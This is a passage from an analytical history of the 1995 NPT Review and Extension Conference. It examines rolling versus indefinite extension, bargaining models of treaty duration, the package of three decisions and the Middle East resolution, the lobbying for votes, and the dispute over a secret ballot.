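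Automatic renewal does, however, address much of the fear that an end date would lead states to prepare for a lapse. In the example of the two neighbours, where the treaty had a 20 per cent chance of lapsing, A had reason to prepare once it thought B was more than 20 per cent likely to be preparing. If automatic renewal cut the chance of a lapse to 5 per cent, that threshold would rise to 80 per cent. The design chosen by the sponsors of L.3 was therefore fairly safe, but largely because it would be so hard to use as a threat.

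L.3, the proposal for a 25-year rolling extension, probably had more sympathisers than its 14 sponsors. ACRONYM reported that delegates discussing how to vote among several options worried that an early ballot might eliminate it, though they assumed it was the second choice of many countries. Even after the decision, Jordan said L.3 offered the best solution. But its supporters did not agree on the length of the periods until a meeting of non-aligned ministers in Bandung, Indonesia, in the second week of the conference. Rauf and Johnson think the proposal might have attracted wider support if the non-aligned leaders had made it months earlier. By the time they did, most members already favoured indefinite extension.

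### Was a second extension conference legal?

Critics could object that Venezuela's design had no basis in the treaty. Article X.2 provides for "a conference" 25 years after entry into force, and no article provides for a second extension conference. Bunn thought there was a strong case that a second one would be illegal. He was discussing a different proposal, from non-aligned states that wanted to extend the treaty by only two years if there was no test ban by 1995, and then meet again. He warned that the NPT could end in 1997 if the second meeting had no power to extend it. Under Venezuela's plan, the treaty could end in 2020 for the same reason, even if nearly every member wanted it to continue.

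To get around the problem, Bunn proposed that the 1995 conference take the whole decision by extending the treaty for an open-ended series of periods. A later conference could end the series, but it would not be an extension conference because it would not extend anything. The distinction is small, since in both cases members would meet in 2020 and could decide whether the treaty survived, but it matters if someone disputes the result. If the later conference turned out to have no legal power, a treaty that renewed itself would continue, whereas one that needed a fresh extension would end.

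The objection therefore holds against Venezuela's version, but not against renewable terms in general. Even Graham had allowed for a series of 25-year terms. The problem also might not have mattered in practice. If all the members had agreed in 2020 to carry on, probably no one would have stopped them. The danger was that a single government wanting nuclear weapons could claim, with a respectable legal argument, that the treaty no longer bound it.

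Taylhardat told Welsh that the proposal discussed at Bandung was in a way Venezuela's own, with some minor changes. If those changes included the switch to automatic renewal, he understated them, because automatic renewal removed the legal problem and reversed the default rule.

### A trial period

Political scientists have since offered more general reasons for limiting an agreement's length. Barbara Koremenos developed one in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, states expect to gain from an agreement but can learn how the gains will be divided only from experience under it. A state that fears a bad share may refuse to sign a permanent agreement but accept one that members can renegotiate after a limited time.

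In a hypothetical example, two states sign an agreement that produces 10 units of gain a year for 50 years. They hope to receive 5 each, but one will receive 8 and the other 2, and neither knows which it will be. A shortfall hurts a state more than a windfall helps it, so each values a share of 5 at 5, a share of 8 at only 7 and a share of 2 at only 1. Before signing, each expects an average value of 4 a year. If they meet after ten years and reset the division to 5 each, they expect 4 a year for the first ten years and 5 a year for the next 40. The renegotiation itself reduces each state's total by 15.

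A second version has less uncertainty. The shares turn out to be 6 and 4, which the states value at 5.8 and 3.8.

| Possible shares | Value to each state of a permanent agreement | Value of a ten-year trial and renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 2 | 200 | 225 |
| 6 and 4 | 240 | 233 |

The trial is worthwhile only when the states are very unsure how the gains will be divided. Koremenos adds that it is worth less when there is more noise, her term for other events that make it hard to see what the agreement itself has done. If ten years had only a one in four chance of revealing the true division, the trial in the first row would be worth 195, and a permanent agreement would be slightly better.

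Koremenos used the NPT as her detailed case study and argued that its negotiators adopted the solution her model predicts. The history supports her account of uncertainty, which lay behind the Swiss and West German objections to a permanent treaty. But the NPT fits the second half of the model less well, because its members had a trial period without a real power to renegotiate afterwards. The 1995 conference could set the treaty's duration, but members could redistribute the gains only through the amendment procedure, which allowed vetoes.

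Her argument also supports rolling terms less than it may seem to. If 25 years had taught the members how the treaty worked, they had less need for another trial. A second term makes sense only if they expected new uncertainties, such as a neighbour acquiring nuclear weapons, or if they wanted the renewal date as a chance to bargain rather than to learn.

### Why states fight harder over long agreements

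In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon points out that states must first agree on terms and then keep to them. A long future makes an agreement easier to enforce, because a state that cheats has more to lose. But it also makes the terms harder to settle, because each side will live with them for longer and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

Suppose two states disagree over terms worth 2 units a year to whichever side gets its way, and each loses 5 units for every year without an agreement. If the agreement will last five years, winning is worth 10 units, so holding out for another year is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will give way in that year is above 50 per cent. If the agreement will last 50 years, winning is worth 100 units, and a chance of just over 5 per cent is enough. Both sides may then hold out for years,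 even though both would gain from signing at once.

This is a good argument for starting with a limited term. Italy and West Germany, which joined the treaty in the 1970s, might have held out for longer if it had been permanent. However, a limited term can encourage cheating as it nears its end. Suppose that cheating brings a one-time gain of 30 units and destroys cooperation worth 5 units a year. A state has no reason to cheat when 25 years remain, since it would lose 125 units, but it has a reason when fewer than six years remain. Automatic renewal largely removes this problem. With two years left and a 90 per cent chance of another 25-year period, a cheating state would still expect to lose more than 120 units.

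Applied to 1995, Fearon's reasoning supports part of the leverage argument. A non-nuclear state that accepted a weak disarmament promise along with a 25-year period could ask for a better one in 2020. Under indefinite extension, it would have no later vote to trade, so it had more reason to hold out for strong terms at once. But holding out works only if delay hurts the other side. If Graham was right that the treaty would continue when a conference failed to decide, the nuclear-weapon states could wait.

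## The case for permanence with review, and the package of 1995

Supporters of a renewable term wanted a future vote on whether to extend the treaty again, to keep pressure on the nuclear-weapon states, but supporters of indefinite extension thought such a vote was too dangerous. A third group of governments wanted to make the treaty permanent and apply the pressure through more frequent reviews, which would measure every member against an agreed list of goals. This position prevailed on 11 May 1995. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, described the outcome that day as "permanence with accountability", according to the record of the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference.

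Dhanapala, the conference president, came to favour this approach in the second week. Dhanapala and Rydell explain that many non-nuclear states feared losing their leverage over disarmament, and that he thought a stronger review process might preserve or even increase that leverage without limiting the extension.

Reviews had some advantages over a renewal vote. A rolling extension would have given members one vote every 25 years, which most of them could not safely use. Reviews could take place almost every year, and a government could complain at one without putting the treaty at risk. A list of goals could also supply the steps and dates missing from Article VI. However, a government that fell short of the goals would face only criticism.

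### South Africa's proposal

South Africa did the most to turn this idea into a proposal, although its diplomats had first favored a different option. In February 1995 they recommended rolling 15-year periods, with a positive vote before each new one, according to du Preez (2026) in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*. Du Preez was then the foreign ministry's desk officer for the treaty.

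On 1 and 2 April the deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, met ministers and officials in Pretoria to settle the country's position. The foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, preferred a limited extension, and his adviser Abdul Minty argued for a single fixed term. Mbeki overruled both. He thought the treaty too important to risk, and compared freedom from the threat of nuclear annihilation to a basic human right. He proposed that South Africa support indefinite extension on the basis of a set of principles. These would carry moral weight, and states could regard them as binding, but they could not bring the treaty down. Du Preez and his colleague Peter Goosen wrote the first version of the principles overnight, together with ideas for improving the reviews.

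Others remember the origin of the principles differently. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti, 2020) records a 2018 meeting where former negotiators compared their recollections. Sven Jurschewsky, a Canadian diplomat, traced the principles to private talks with Goosen that began beside a pool table at a manor house near Southampton. Minty replied that diplomats had no authority to hold such talks and that the principles came from a debate he had led inside South Africa. Harald Müller, a German adviser who heard the first conversation, said it covered stronger reviews and "yardsticks" only in general terms. These accounts are mostly compatible if Goosen already had the idea when Mbeki asked for something like it. Canada had reason to keep quiet about its part, since Jurschewsky believed that open Canadian support would have damaged South Africa's standing among the non-aligned states.

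Nzo presented the proposal to the conference on 19 April. He said South Africa supported indefinite extension in principle, and ruled out both a fixed term and any conditions on the treaty's future existence, because either could end the treaty. The principles would be a "lodestar" and a "yardstick" for members' conduct at every review conference, but would not amend the treaty. They covered a test-ban treaty, a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, cuts in arsenals, inspections, nuclear-weapon-free zones, access to nuclear energy and promises not to attack non-nuclear states with nuclear weapons. Nzo also proposed a committee to study how to improve the reviews.

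The speech carried unusual weight because South Africa had dismantled its own nuclear weapons and Nelson Mandela's government had been in office for less than a year. Participants at the 2018 meeting recalled that many non-aligned governments disliked the South African position but found it hard to oppose. Dhanapala asked the delegation to write the first draft of what became Decision 2.

### Mexico's drafts and the president's group

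Mexico was working on a similar combination. On 21 April it circulated a paper of goals for members to annex to any decision on extension. The goals included nuclear disarmament, a test-ban treaty and a ban on producing weapons material. Mexico also wanted each review conference to set specific objectives, with time frames where possible, and to create a way to negotiate in the periods between conferences. Its draft resolution of 1 May left the length of the extension open. A later revision made the extension indefinite and called on the nuclear-weapon states to "cease all production" of nuclear weapons.

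Mexico's approach differed from South Africa's mainly in putting the extension and the goals into one resolution. Jurschewsky complained that Mexico had taken ideas from the Canadian delegation and turned them into conditions. The complaint seems overstated, because the 1 May draft, as Dhanapala and Rydell describe it, contained mostly appeals and requests. Still, a single text would have made it easier to argue that the treaty's permanence depended on the goals. Dhanapala asked the South Africans for two documents, one on principles and one on the reviews, which left the extension for a third.

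He negotiated these texts in a small group known as the Presidential Consultations, which began in earnest in the second week. Its 25 members were the five nuclear-weapon states, the coordinators of the regional and political groups, the main officers of the conference, and other countries whose views he thought the group needed, including Egypt, Indonesia, Iran, Malaysia, Mexico and South Africa. He admired the non-proliferation records of Argentina and Finland but left them out to keep the group small enough to work. The coordinators were supposed to report to their members and bring back replies, but only one delegation in seven was in the room, and according to the summary by Onderco and Nuti, most delegations had no part in the wording.

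The group did not settle everything. Thomas Graham, who represented the United States, recalled that about 20 to 25 delegates resolved major issues at the Australian ambassador's apartment roughly three days before the decisions. Minty recalled that when a delegate from one of the nuclear-weapon states dismissed South Africa's language on disarmament, some of Minty's own colleagues let it pass. He went into the meeting and warned that South Africa might withdraw its proposal, and the delegate's government backed down.

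Indonesia made the next important contribution. Its foreign minister, Ali Alatas, arrived in New York from the non-aligned meeting in Bandung, which had failed to agree on a common position. He met Dhanapala on 5 May and asked for explicit links between the documents, so that the text making the treaty permanent would at least refer to the promises that came with it. On 8 May Indonesia proposed longer preparatory meetings and a list of disarmament objectives. These objectives went into the South African text, which is why its title includes the words "Principles and Objectives".

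### Three drafts on the table

The deadline for proposals on extension was 6 p.m. on 5 May. The conference received three, and the UN record lists their sponsors as follows.

| Draft | Sponsors | Length of extension | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L.1/Rev.1 | Mexico | Indefinite | Goals on disarmament and other subjects, and stronger reviews |
| L.2 | Canada on behalf of 103 states, with 8 more later | Indefinite | Nothing |
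| L.3 | Indonesia and 10 other states, with 3 more later | Successive 25-year periods | Review conferences that would set specific objectives |

Canada's draft eventually had 111 sponsors, more than the 90 votes the treaty required. Du Preez doubts that this settled the matter, because several non-aligned delegates told the South Africans privately that they had signed without instructions from their capitals. He cites estimates by two advocacy groups that only 63 to 73 states favoured unconditional indefinite extension, while about 92 preferred something else or were undecided. Those figures are much lower than the 103 supporters in the unofficial count published after the general debate, perhaps because some governments wanted permanence only if it came with promises.

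Dhanapala also thought the result was uncertain. Mexico's draft appealed to many of the states that had sponsored Canada's, and some of them might have switched to it in a vote among three drafts. Permanence in some form therefore had a fairly secure majority, but it was less certain that a majority would support permanence with nothing attached. On 8 May he told the conference that none of the drafts had general support and obtained a 48-hour delay to look for a text that did.

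### Decision 1: more frequent reviews

The 1995 package consists of three decisions and a resolution adopted by the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995). In Decision 1, on strengthening the review process, the members agreed to continue holding review conferences every five years, with the next in 2000. A preparatory committee, open to all members, would normally meet for ten working days in each of the three years before a conference. Westdal told the delegates that the committee and conference meetings, which would fall in four years out of every five, would be like visits to the dentist.

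The change in these committees' agenda mattered more than the number of meetings. They had dealt largely with procedure, and members did not exchange views on substance at one until the run-up to 1995. Under Decision 1, they would consider "principles, objectives and ways" to promote the full implementation of the treaty, including those in Decision 2, and make recommendations to the review conference. The conference would judge how far members had carried out their undertakings and identify where they should make further progress.

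Several governments shaped the text. Germany supplied an outline on 1 May that included the forward look. Dhanapala's first draft set preparatory sessions at one week, and Indonesia got them extended to ten working days. Indonesia also asked the United States to let these meetings resemble review conferences, and the Americans did not object. The Russians were more doubtful because they feared the meetings would be used to negotiate new obligations.

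That fear was probably excessive. The preparatory committees could only make recommendations, and the decision contained no penalty for a state that ignored them. Mexico's idea of negotiations between conferences was dropped. Before the conference, Dhanapala had suggested an executive council to discuss alleged violations of the treaty, but Decision 1 created no such body. Members would have more opportunities to question a government about its record but would gain no new power over that government.

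### Decision 2: principles and objectives

Decision 2 has 20 numbered paragraphs on membership, non-proliferation, disarmament, nuclear-weapon-free zones, security assurances, inspections and peaceful uses. The paragraphs on disarmament were the most important to the states that had wanted to keep a renewal vote. They contain a "programme of action" with three parts:

- completion of negotiations on a test-ban treaty "no later than 1996", with the nuclear-weapon states exercising "utmost restraint" until it entered into force
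- "immediate commencement and early conclusion" of talks on a treaty to ban the production of fissile material, the plutonium and enriched uranium used in weapons
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the nuclear-weapon states to cut arsenals worldwide and, in the end, to eliminate them

Only the test ban had a deadline, and it applied to finishing the negotiations, not to bringing the treaty into force. The phrase "utmost restraint" did not settle whether a state could test in the meantime. The talks on fissile material had no end date, and the members had not agreed whether the ban should cover existing stocks as well as new production. The promise to reduce arsenals contained no numbers, so a state could satisfy it for a while with very modest cuts.

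This vagueness was deliberate. Malaysia's delegate said that his country and others had proposed specific, time-bound objectives, but that the nuclear-weapon states and their supporters had rejected them. Graham remembered less of a struggle. In about November 1994 he had written a memorandum to his own government listing what it would have to accept in return for indefinite extension, and the final text was not very different. He believed that Washington could also have accepted legally binding promises not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members.

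Russia's Grigory Berdennikov explained why no such promise emerged. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had agreed on a common formula in Geneva shortly before the conference, but China insisted on a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. Russia did not want to bind itself while China remained free. Decision 2 therefore provides only that members should consider further steps, which "could take the form" of a binding instrument.

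Decision 2 was still an advance on Article VI. The drafters of 1968 had refused to name any particular disarmament measure, but now all the nuclear-weapon states accepted three, including the completion of test-ban negotiations by 1996. At a later review, a government could ask whether that deadline had been met, which is much easier to answer than whether a state had negotiated in good faith.

The text also placed expectations on non-nuclear states, which supporters of the package stressed more than its critics did. Under the text, members should ask the International Atomic Energy Agency to investigate any concerns about a breach of safeguards, and exporters should sell nuclear material and equipment only to non-nuclear states that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, note that India and Pakistan, which were outside the treaty,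 had been trying to avoid this inspection requirement. They add that members tied the right to peaceful nuclear energy to Article III, on inspections, as well as to Articles I and II. Westdal said the reviews would make all members more accountable, "not alone the weapon States".

### Decision 3: a majority exists

Dhanapala wrote the extension decision himself. He began on 1 May with a handwritten outline, which he showed only to two colleagues from his own delegation. His draft of 7 May had the conference decide "by consensus" that a majority existed for indefinite extension. Some states objected to the phrase "by consensus" because they would accept that most members wanted a permanent treaty but not that they wanted one themselves. He removed it, and under the final text, "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, "the Treaty shall continue in force indefinitely".

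This wording allowed opponents to let the decision pass without endorsing it. Canada's list of sponsors was evidence that the majority existed. A delegate who disliked permanence could accept that fact, stay silent when the president asked for objections, and state his disagreement afterwards.

The preamble contains the links that Alatas had wanted. In it, members affirmed the need to carry out reviews "in a strengthened manner" and, to this end, emphasised Decisions 1 and 2. Dhanapala wanted later readers to know the context in which governments had accepted a permanent treaty. But the clause that extends the treaty does not mention the other decisions.

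### The Middle East resolution

By 9 May the three decisions were almost ready, but the Arab states had not agreed to let them pass. They objected that a permanent treaty would bind them while Israel, with its uninspected nuclear facilities, stayed outside it.

Egypt had pursued the matter for years. Nabil Fahmy, a member of its delegation, told the 2018 meeting that his country joined the treaty in 1981 assuming that the major powers would help to bring Israel in. In 1994 Egypt's foreign minister, Amr Moussa, warned Graham that Egypt would not support indefinite extension unless Israel took at least a step towards membership. Graham asked Israeli officials for "just some small step", and the American secretary of state travelled to the region twice, but Israel took no such step. Regional arms control talks and direct talks between Egypt and Israel also failed.

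When the conference opened, Egypt assumed that the extension would pass and set out to get something in exchange. Dhanapala's wish to avoid a vote gave Egypt an opportunity. Madeleine Albright, the American ambassador to the United Nations, suggested adopting the extension without a vote while the United States declined to support an Arab resolution on the Middle East. Fahmy replied that the members would vote on both texts or on neither. Egypt expected to lose a vote on the extension, but the vote would still have put the division on record.

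Fourteen Arab states submitted their draft resolution on 9 May. It expressed deep concern about Israel's uninspected facilities and called on Israel to join the treaty without delay. It also called for practical steps towards a regional zone free of all weapons of mass destruction, and invited the nuclear-weapon states to give security guarantees to the treaty's members in the Middle East. Albright told the Egyptians that the United States could not support a resolution that named Israel. Naming every state in the region that had not joined also failed, because Djibouti, Oman and the United Arab Emirates objected to being listed with Israel. President Mubarak did not take a call from Vice President Gore. President Clinton wrote to Mubarak, who told his delegation to carry on.

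The delegates broke the deadlock with general language, some of it from a committee report on which members had already agreed. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Arab draft of 9 May | Resolution of 11 May |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of the treaty | Israel should join "without delay" | All states in the region that have not joined, "without exception", should do so "as soon as possible" |
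| Uninspected facilities | Deep concern about Israel's | Concern about those in the Middle East |
| Security guarantees for the region's members | An invitation to the nuclear-weapon states | References to earlier texts in the preamble only |
| Zone free of weapons of mass destruction | Practical steps by states in the region, and help from other members | Practical steps by states in the region, and "utmost efforts" by all members, in particular the nuclear-weapon states |

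The resolution was weaker mainly because it no longer named Israel. It still called for the zone, but it set no date and did not provide for a conference or assign anyone to organise one.

Egypt and its partners would not sponsor a text on the Middle East that left out Israel's name. Fahmy said that public opinion at home made sponsoring one impossible, since Egypt named Israel in a similar resolution at the UN General Assembly every year. The treaty's three depositaries, the United States, Russia and Britain, were therefore chosen as sponsors instead. Fahmy remembered suggesting them, while Graham attributed the idea to Dhanapala. Fahmy thought their sponsorship would give the text more weight than Arab sponsorship would. Graham agreed to the arrangement because the extension was at stake and because his government had promised Egypt to do what it could.

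The other two sponsors gave the matter little thought. Britain's Michael Weston agreed without reading the text or consulting London. He feared that his side would lose the extension at the last moment because of the dispute, and he thought the resolution was a concession worth making. Berdennikov did read it, but doubted that his delegation had time to report to Moscow first. These recollections are more than twenty years old, but the record also shows haste. The sponsors submitted the resolution on 10 May, and most delegations first saw it the next morning, in English only.

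### Adoption on 11 May

The final meeting on the extension was due to begin at ten in the morning, but Dhanapala opened it at ten past twelve. Iran had objected to the resolution's praise for the Middle East peace process, and according to Graham, delegates stood around the Iranian ambassador's seat for an hour and a half or more until they found words he could accept. In the new wording, the peace process, "as well as other efforts", contributed to a zone free of nuclear weapons.

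Jayantha Dhanapala, the conference president, told the delegates that a majority existed for indefinite extension and that a vote was unnecessary. Nobody objected, and the conference adopted the three decisions together. The sponsors of the Mexican, Canadian and Indonesian drafts did not press for action on them. The members then waived the 24-hour notice rule and adopted the Middle East resolution, also without a vote.

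Twelve delegations spoke afterwards, and four of them disagreed with the extension. Syria could not accept it unless Israel joined the treaty, and called the resolution "devoid of any meaning" until then. Egypt had wanted a limited term. Nigeria recorded its "inability to support" permanence but would not block the majority. Malaysia denied that there was a consensus and said a secret ballot would have produced a different result. China welcomed the extension but added that nobody should read it as perpetuating the right of five states to possess nuclear weapons.

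The members therefore agreed not to prevent the treaty from becoming permanent, though not all of them agreed to make it so. Kimball and Rydell describe this as "a consensus that a majority existed".

### Which parts were binding

Only Decision 3 was legally binding. Article X.2 let a majority of the parties decide how long to extend the treaty, so the decision bound Syria and Nigeria as much as Canada. New duties on testing or arsenals would have required an amendment.

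The wording reflects this division, since the treaty "shall" continue in force, while in Decisions 1 and 2 the members agreed on what they "should" do. Decision 1 had a firmer basis than Decision 2 because Article VIII already allowed a majority to obtain a review conference every five years. The disarmament promises and the Middle East resolution depended on the members keeping their word.

Dhanapala told the delegates that Decisions 1 and 2 were "politically-binding". He meant that governments were obliged to honour them, and he thought the obligation extended to later governments as well. A state that broke one of these promises would have to answer to the other members at the next review.

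### Was the extension conditional?

Some members believed they had accepted permanence only in exchange for the rest of the package. Iran's delegate, Sirous Nasseri, was the most direct, saying that the decisions on principles and reviews were "part and parcel of the extension decision" and had made possible a "conditional indefinite extension". Egypt also treated the four texts as a package. Dhanapala's account gives them some support, since he was convinced that the members would never have agreed to indefinite extension without a vote if the other texts had not accompanied it. Even Graham wrote after the conference that failing to meet the obligations in Decision 2, especially on reductions, would "endanger the permanent status of the NPT".

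The nuclear-weapon states and their allies had worked hard to exclude this reading. For Graham, a condition would have meant that the treaty ended if, for example, nobody signed a test ban in 1996. He was willing to make political concessions for the extension but not to put the treaty at risk. Berdennikov said that avoiding conditions was Russia's most important aim. Müller gave the German government's legal reasons: a condition would have changed the substance of the treaty, so members might have had to amend and ratify it again, and no one could say what would happen if a condition went unmet.

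Müller recalled that a late draft listed the three decisions in a single sentence. Mary Lee Hoinkes, an American delegate, feared that others would use this to argue that the extension depended on the principles. She did not want to start a debate by raising it herself, so she asked the Germans to. Their ambassador proposed, as an editorial matter, putting each decision on its own line, and the president gavelled the change through before anyone objected.

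Legally, the case against conditionality is much stronger. The only reason Decision 3 gives for the extension is that a majority existed, and later events could not change that. The package contains no test of whether members have kept the promises and no consequence if they have not. South Africa, which had proposed the principles, had also rejected conditions from the start. After the adoption, its delegate asked all states to carry out the decisions without "reservation, qualification or conditionality".

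Iran's argument describes the bargain better than it describes the law, but it is too broad even as an account of the bargain. The number of sponsors for Canada's draft suggests that indefinite extension would probably have passed in a vote. The promises secured the silence of the states that opposed it. Those states gave up the chance to show how divided the members were, and they could not get it back if the nuclear-weapon states later broke their word. Their remaining legal option was to leave the treaty under Article X.1, which Dhanapala feared some of them might eventually do.

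### No agreement on the treaty's record

The conference also had to review how members had carried out the treaty since 1990. It failed to agree on a final declaration, one day after deciding to strengthen the review process.

Most of the trouble arose in Main Committee I, which dealt with disarmament and was chaired by Nigeria's Isaac Ayewah. The nuclear-weapon states said they were fully complying with Article VI, and many non-nuclear states disputed this. The committee missed its deadline of 5 May. Three days later it produced 32 pages full of square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed on. One paragraph, on nuclear weapons stationed abroad, appeared in eight versions. By the early evening of 12 May, 19 paragraphs on Article VI were still in brackets. Dhanapala chaired a last attempt at a compromise, then opened the closing meeting at half past ten that night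 without a declaration.

Participants disagreed about the cause of the failure. Graham accused Ayewah of running the committee like a court to try the nuclear-weapon states. Others noted that delegations had moved their senior diplomats into the president's group, leaving the committee without people who could make a deal. In the opening chapter of his book with Rydell, Dhanapala blames a lack of time and warns against reading more into the failure, but in a later chapter he concedes that this does not fully explain it. The non-aligned states had already compromised a great deal and did not want to weaken their position further, while the nuclear-weapon states had won the extension and probably saw little reason to concede more.

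The second explanation is more convincing, because the order of events had changed. Dhanapala had originally planned to complete the review by the end of the third week and leave the fourth for the extension. The non-nuclear states would then have negotiated over the disarmament record while the nuclear-weapon states still needed their agreement on how long the treaty would last.

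## Whether the end date gave non-nuclear states leverage

The end date gave the non-nuclear states some leverage, but no government could use it alone. The nuclear-weapon states were more generous in the months before the conference, when they were unsure they had the votes, than at its end, when the treaty was already permanent. Dhanapala then asked them for more flexibility on disarmament, and Rauf and Johnson report that he got none. Critics of indefinite extension concluded that the non-nuclear states had given their leverage away, though it was weaker than these critics supposed.

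### Concessions before the vote

The approaching vote affected American policy as early as 1993. The year before, Congress had imposed a nine-month halt on American nuclear tests. When the halt ended, the law allowed the president to extend it or conduct up to five tests a year for three years. Thomas Graham, then acting head of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told ADST that every other agency at first wanted to test. He argued that if the United States was testing in 1995 while the other nuclear-weapon states were not, it would probably lose the vote on indefinite extension. The energy secretary and the White House science adviser came to agree with him, and President Clinton extended the halt.

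The extension was only one of Graham's arguments against testing. He also warned that testing would make it harder to persuade Ukraine to send its Soviet warheads to Russia, and pointed out that the Defense Department had little use for the tests. Two government scientists then told the cabinet that American weapons would remain safe and reliable for at least ten years without testing. Clinton might have reached the same decision even if the treaty had had no end date.

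More concessions followed as the conference approached. The dates below come from ACRONYM. Dhanapala and Rydell describe the American decision on the ten-year exit but do not date it.

| Concession | When | Evidence that the vote caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The United States stops asking for a right to leave the test-ban treaty after ten years | Before the conference | Gore presented it to the delegates as a reason for confidence |
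| Negotiators in Geneva agree on a mandate for talks to ban production of fissile material | 23 March 1995 | Timing only |
| Britain announces that it will withdraw its WE-177 nuclear bombs by the end of 1998 | 4 April 1995 | Timing only |
| Britain and France stop asking for the test ban to exempt safety tests | 6 April 1995 | Timing only |
| The Security Council adopts Resolution 984 on security assurances | 11 April 1995 | An American official says the aim was to win support |

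ACRONYM described the April announcements as rabbits pulled out of a hat in a "sudden fit of anxiety". But the dates are better evidence of why governments announced these steps when they did than of why they decided on them. Test-ban negotiations had begun in January 1994, and the United States wanted a ban for its own reasons. Still, Dhanapala and Rydell consider the American shift on testing crucial to the extension. The non-aligned states had demanded a test ban at every review conference, and two of those conferences had failed or nearly failed over it. Governments needed to believe that a ban was coming, even if it was not ready by 1995.

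The evidence of leverage is strongest for Resolution 984. Dean Rust, who coordinated the American work on it, told ADST that his government expected more support for indefinite extension if the nuclear-weapon states made a new commitment on not using their weapons. Each of the five issued a declaration about when it would refrain from using nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the treaty. In the resolution, the Security Council took note of these declarations and updated a 1968 promise to help states threatened with nuclear attack. Many non-aligned states had wanted a legally binding treaty instead, but Britain and France refused.

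Graham told the meeting recorded by Onderco and Nuti that he had also taken an offer to Indonesia, which led the Non-Aligned Movement. He carried a letter in which Clinton asked President Suharto for support on the extension and said that the United States would look favourably on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South-East Asia. The United States had turned down earlier requests to support such a zone because the US Navy disliked the idea. The offer did not persuade Indonesia, whose officials would not let Graham see Suharto or the foreign minister and told him that the conference would adopt rolling 25-year periods.

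Dhanapala and Rydell found that the nuclear-weapon states made no significant concessions before the conference on several other subjects: export controls, money for nuclear medicine and agriculture in developing countries, and signing the protocols to the South Pacific's nuclear-free-zone treaty. They also saw no effort to persuade the states outside the NPT to join. They call this a "lowest cost strategy", which fits a situation in which the nuclear-weapon states needed more votes but did not expect to concede much to get them.

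### The campaign for votes

In September 1994, at the third of four preparatory meetings, Iran and Mexico outmanoeuvred the Western states on procedure. Barely half the members attended, which alarmed Western governments because an absent state would count against every proposal in 1995. Support for indefinite extension grew over the next eight months, according to counts made by different people.

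| When | Who counted | Support for indefinite extension |
|---|---|---|
| September 1994 | United States government | 50 to 60 states |
| March 1995 | Russian foreign intelligence service | 70 states, and 38 more on certain conditions |
| Shortly before the conference | Campaign for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, an advocacy group | 79 states |
| Opening statements, from 17 April | Rauf and Johnson | About 80 of 116 speakers |
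| 1 May | Canada's list of sponsors | 65 states |
| 4 May | Canada's list of sponsors | 90 states |
| 11 May | Canada's list of sponsors | 111 states |

The first three figures come from Selezneva's *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, a history of the two governments' joint work. They measure different things, since a state could favour indefinite extension without being ready to sponsor it.

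The opening statements are the best guide to what governments were willing to say in public. Of the 116 speakers, 80 supported indefinite extension, ten opposed it, seven proposed alternatives, and about 19 did not commit themselves. Seven of the ten opponents were Arab states. Indefinite extension needed only ten more votes from the 98 other members, many of which had not spoken. The unofficial count of 103 supporters published after the debate seems to have covered the whole membership.

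Britain's Michael Weston called the campaign behind these numbers "the most extensive lobbying campaign that I have ever known", and recalled that it brought delegations to New York from countries with no representatives there. Graham visited more than 50 countries, according to Selezneva, and Russia discussed the extension with about as many. Canada drew up a list of 74 states to approach in March and April: 27 leaning towards indefinite extension, 19 leaning against it and 28 undecided.

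Graham preferred to visit capitals because the people who made decisions were there. But the Canadian diplomat Sven Jurschewsky had noticed that many ambassadors in New York made policy on their own, so Canada also had to win them over one by one.

Some of the persuasion was heavy-handed. ACRONYM reports that Cairo and Pretoria received almost weekly diplomatic approaches, and that other governments spoke of offers and threats involving aid and trade. Mexico had just received a $20 billion American loan when its chief negotiator, Miguel Marín Bosch, was arguing for a short extension. Graham recalled that Clinton asked Mexico's president, Ernesto Zedillo, to remove Marín Bosch, and that Zedillo agreed but "just didn't say when". Marín Bosch later became consul general in Barcelona. The White House also contacted Venezuela's leader about Adolfo Taylhardat, who left the delegation before the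 decision. Venezuela then sponsored Canada's draft.

These cases show that the United States was willing to use pressure, but they don't show that pressure decided the outcome. Graham said that Taylhardat was by then the only Latin American ambassador still opposed and was no threat to the result. Rauf and Johnson argue that most states decided for their own reasons that they needed indefinite extension or something close to it, and that the constant lobbying irritated some governments that already agreed. Rauf had served in the Canadian delegation that collected the signatures, so he had some reason to favor this view. But Rust, who was on the American side, also thought that no more than 15 to 20 governments ever pushed for a limited extension.

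Political scientists disagree about how much American power explains the indefinite extension. Onderco, in *Networked Nonproliferation*, points out that most countries did not at first prefer indefinite extension and that the United States could never have coerced all its opponents. In his account, it succeeded because it stood at the centre of a network of governments and could use its partners to persuade doubters, arrange side deals and neutralise opposition. France, for example, lobbied Benin. *A Subtle Call to Greatness* puts more weight on the end of the Cold War, which left only one superpower and so gave states that disliked the treaty less room to evade pressure.

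The two explanations are compatible, and Onderco is probably right about how the votes were won. The lobbying by Russia and Canada is hard to describe as American coercion. But Russia might once have offered the opponents an alternative, and its campaigning on the same side as the United States helped a great deal.

Some of the supporters also had leverage. Harald Müller, the German adviser, recalled that Sweden, Austria and Ireland were reluctant to accept indefinite extension without something in return, and that his government feared a vote might split the European Union. Rauf and Johnson say that Australia, New Zealand, Sweden and Switzerland delayed signing Canada's list because they did not want it to cut short the talks on disarmament principles and reviews. Ukraine asked for security assurances in the text of the resolution in return for its signature. Russia refused, because other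 states might then have asked for their own amendments, and persuaded Ukraine to sign without the assurances.

### The fight over a secret ballot

If some governments supported indefinite extension only because of pressure, a secret vote might have revealed it. Governments had agreed on all the rules of procedure except rule 28.3, on how to take the extension decision. They met on 14 and 15 April, just before the conference, to settle it. The Western and Eastern European states wanted an open vote, and most of the non-aligned states wanted a secret ballot to protect delegates from reprisals. One proposed compromise would have made only the final round of voting public. Some non-aligned delegates suggested voting on whether to vote in secret, but the other side refused.

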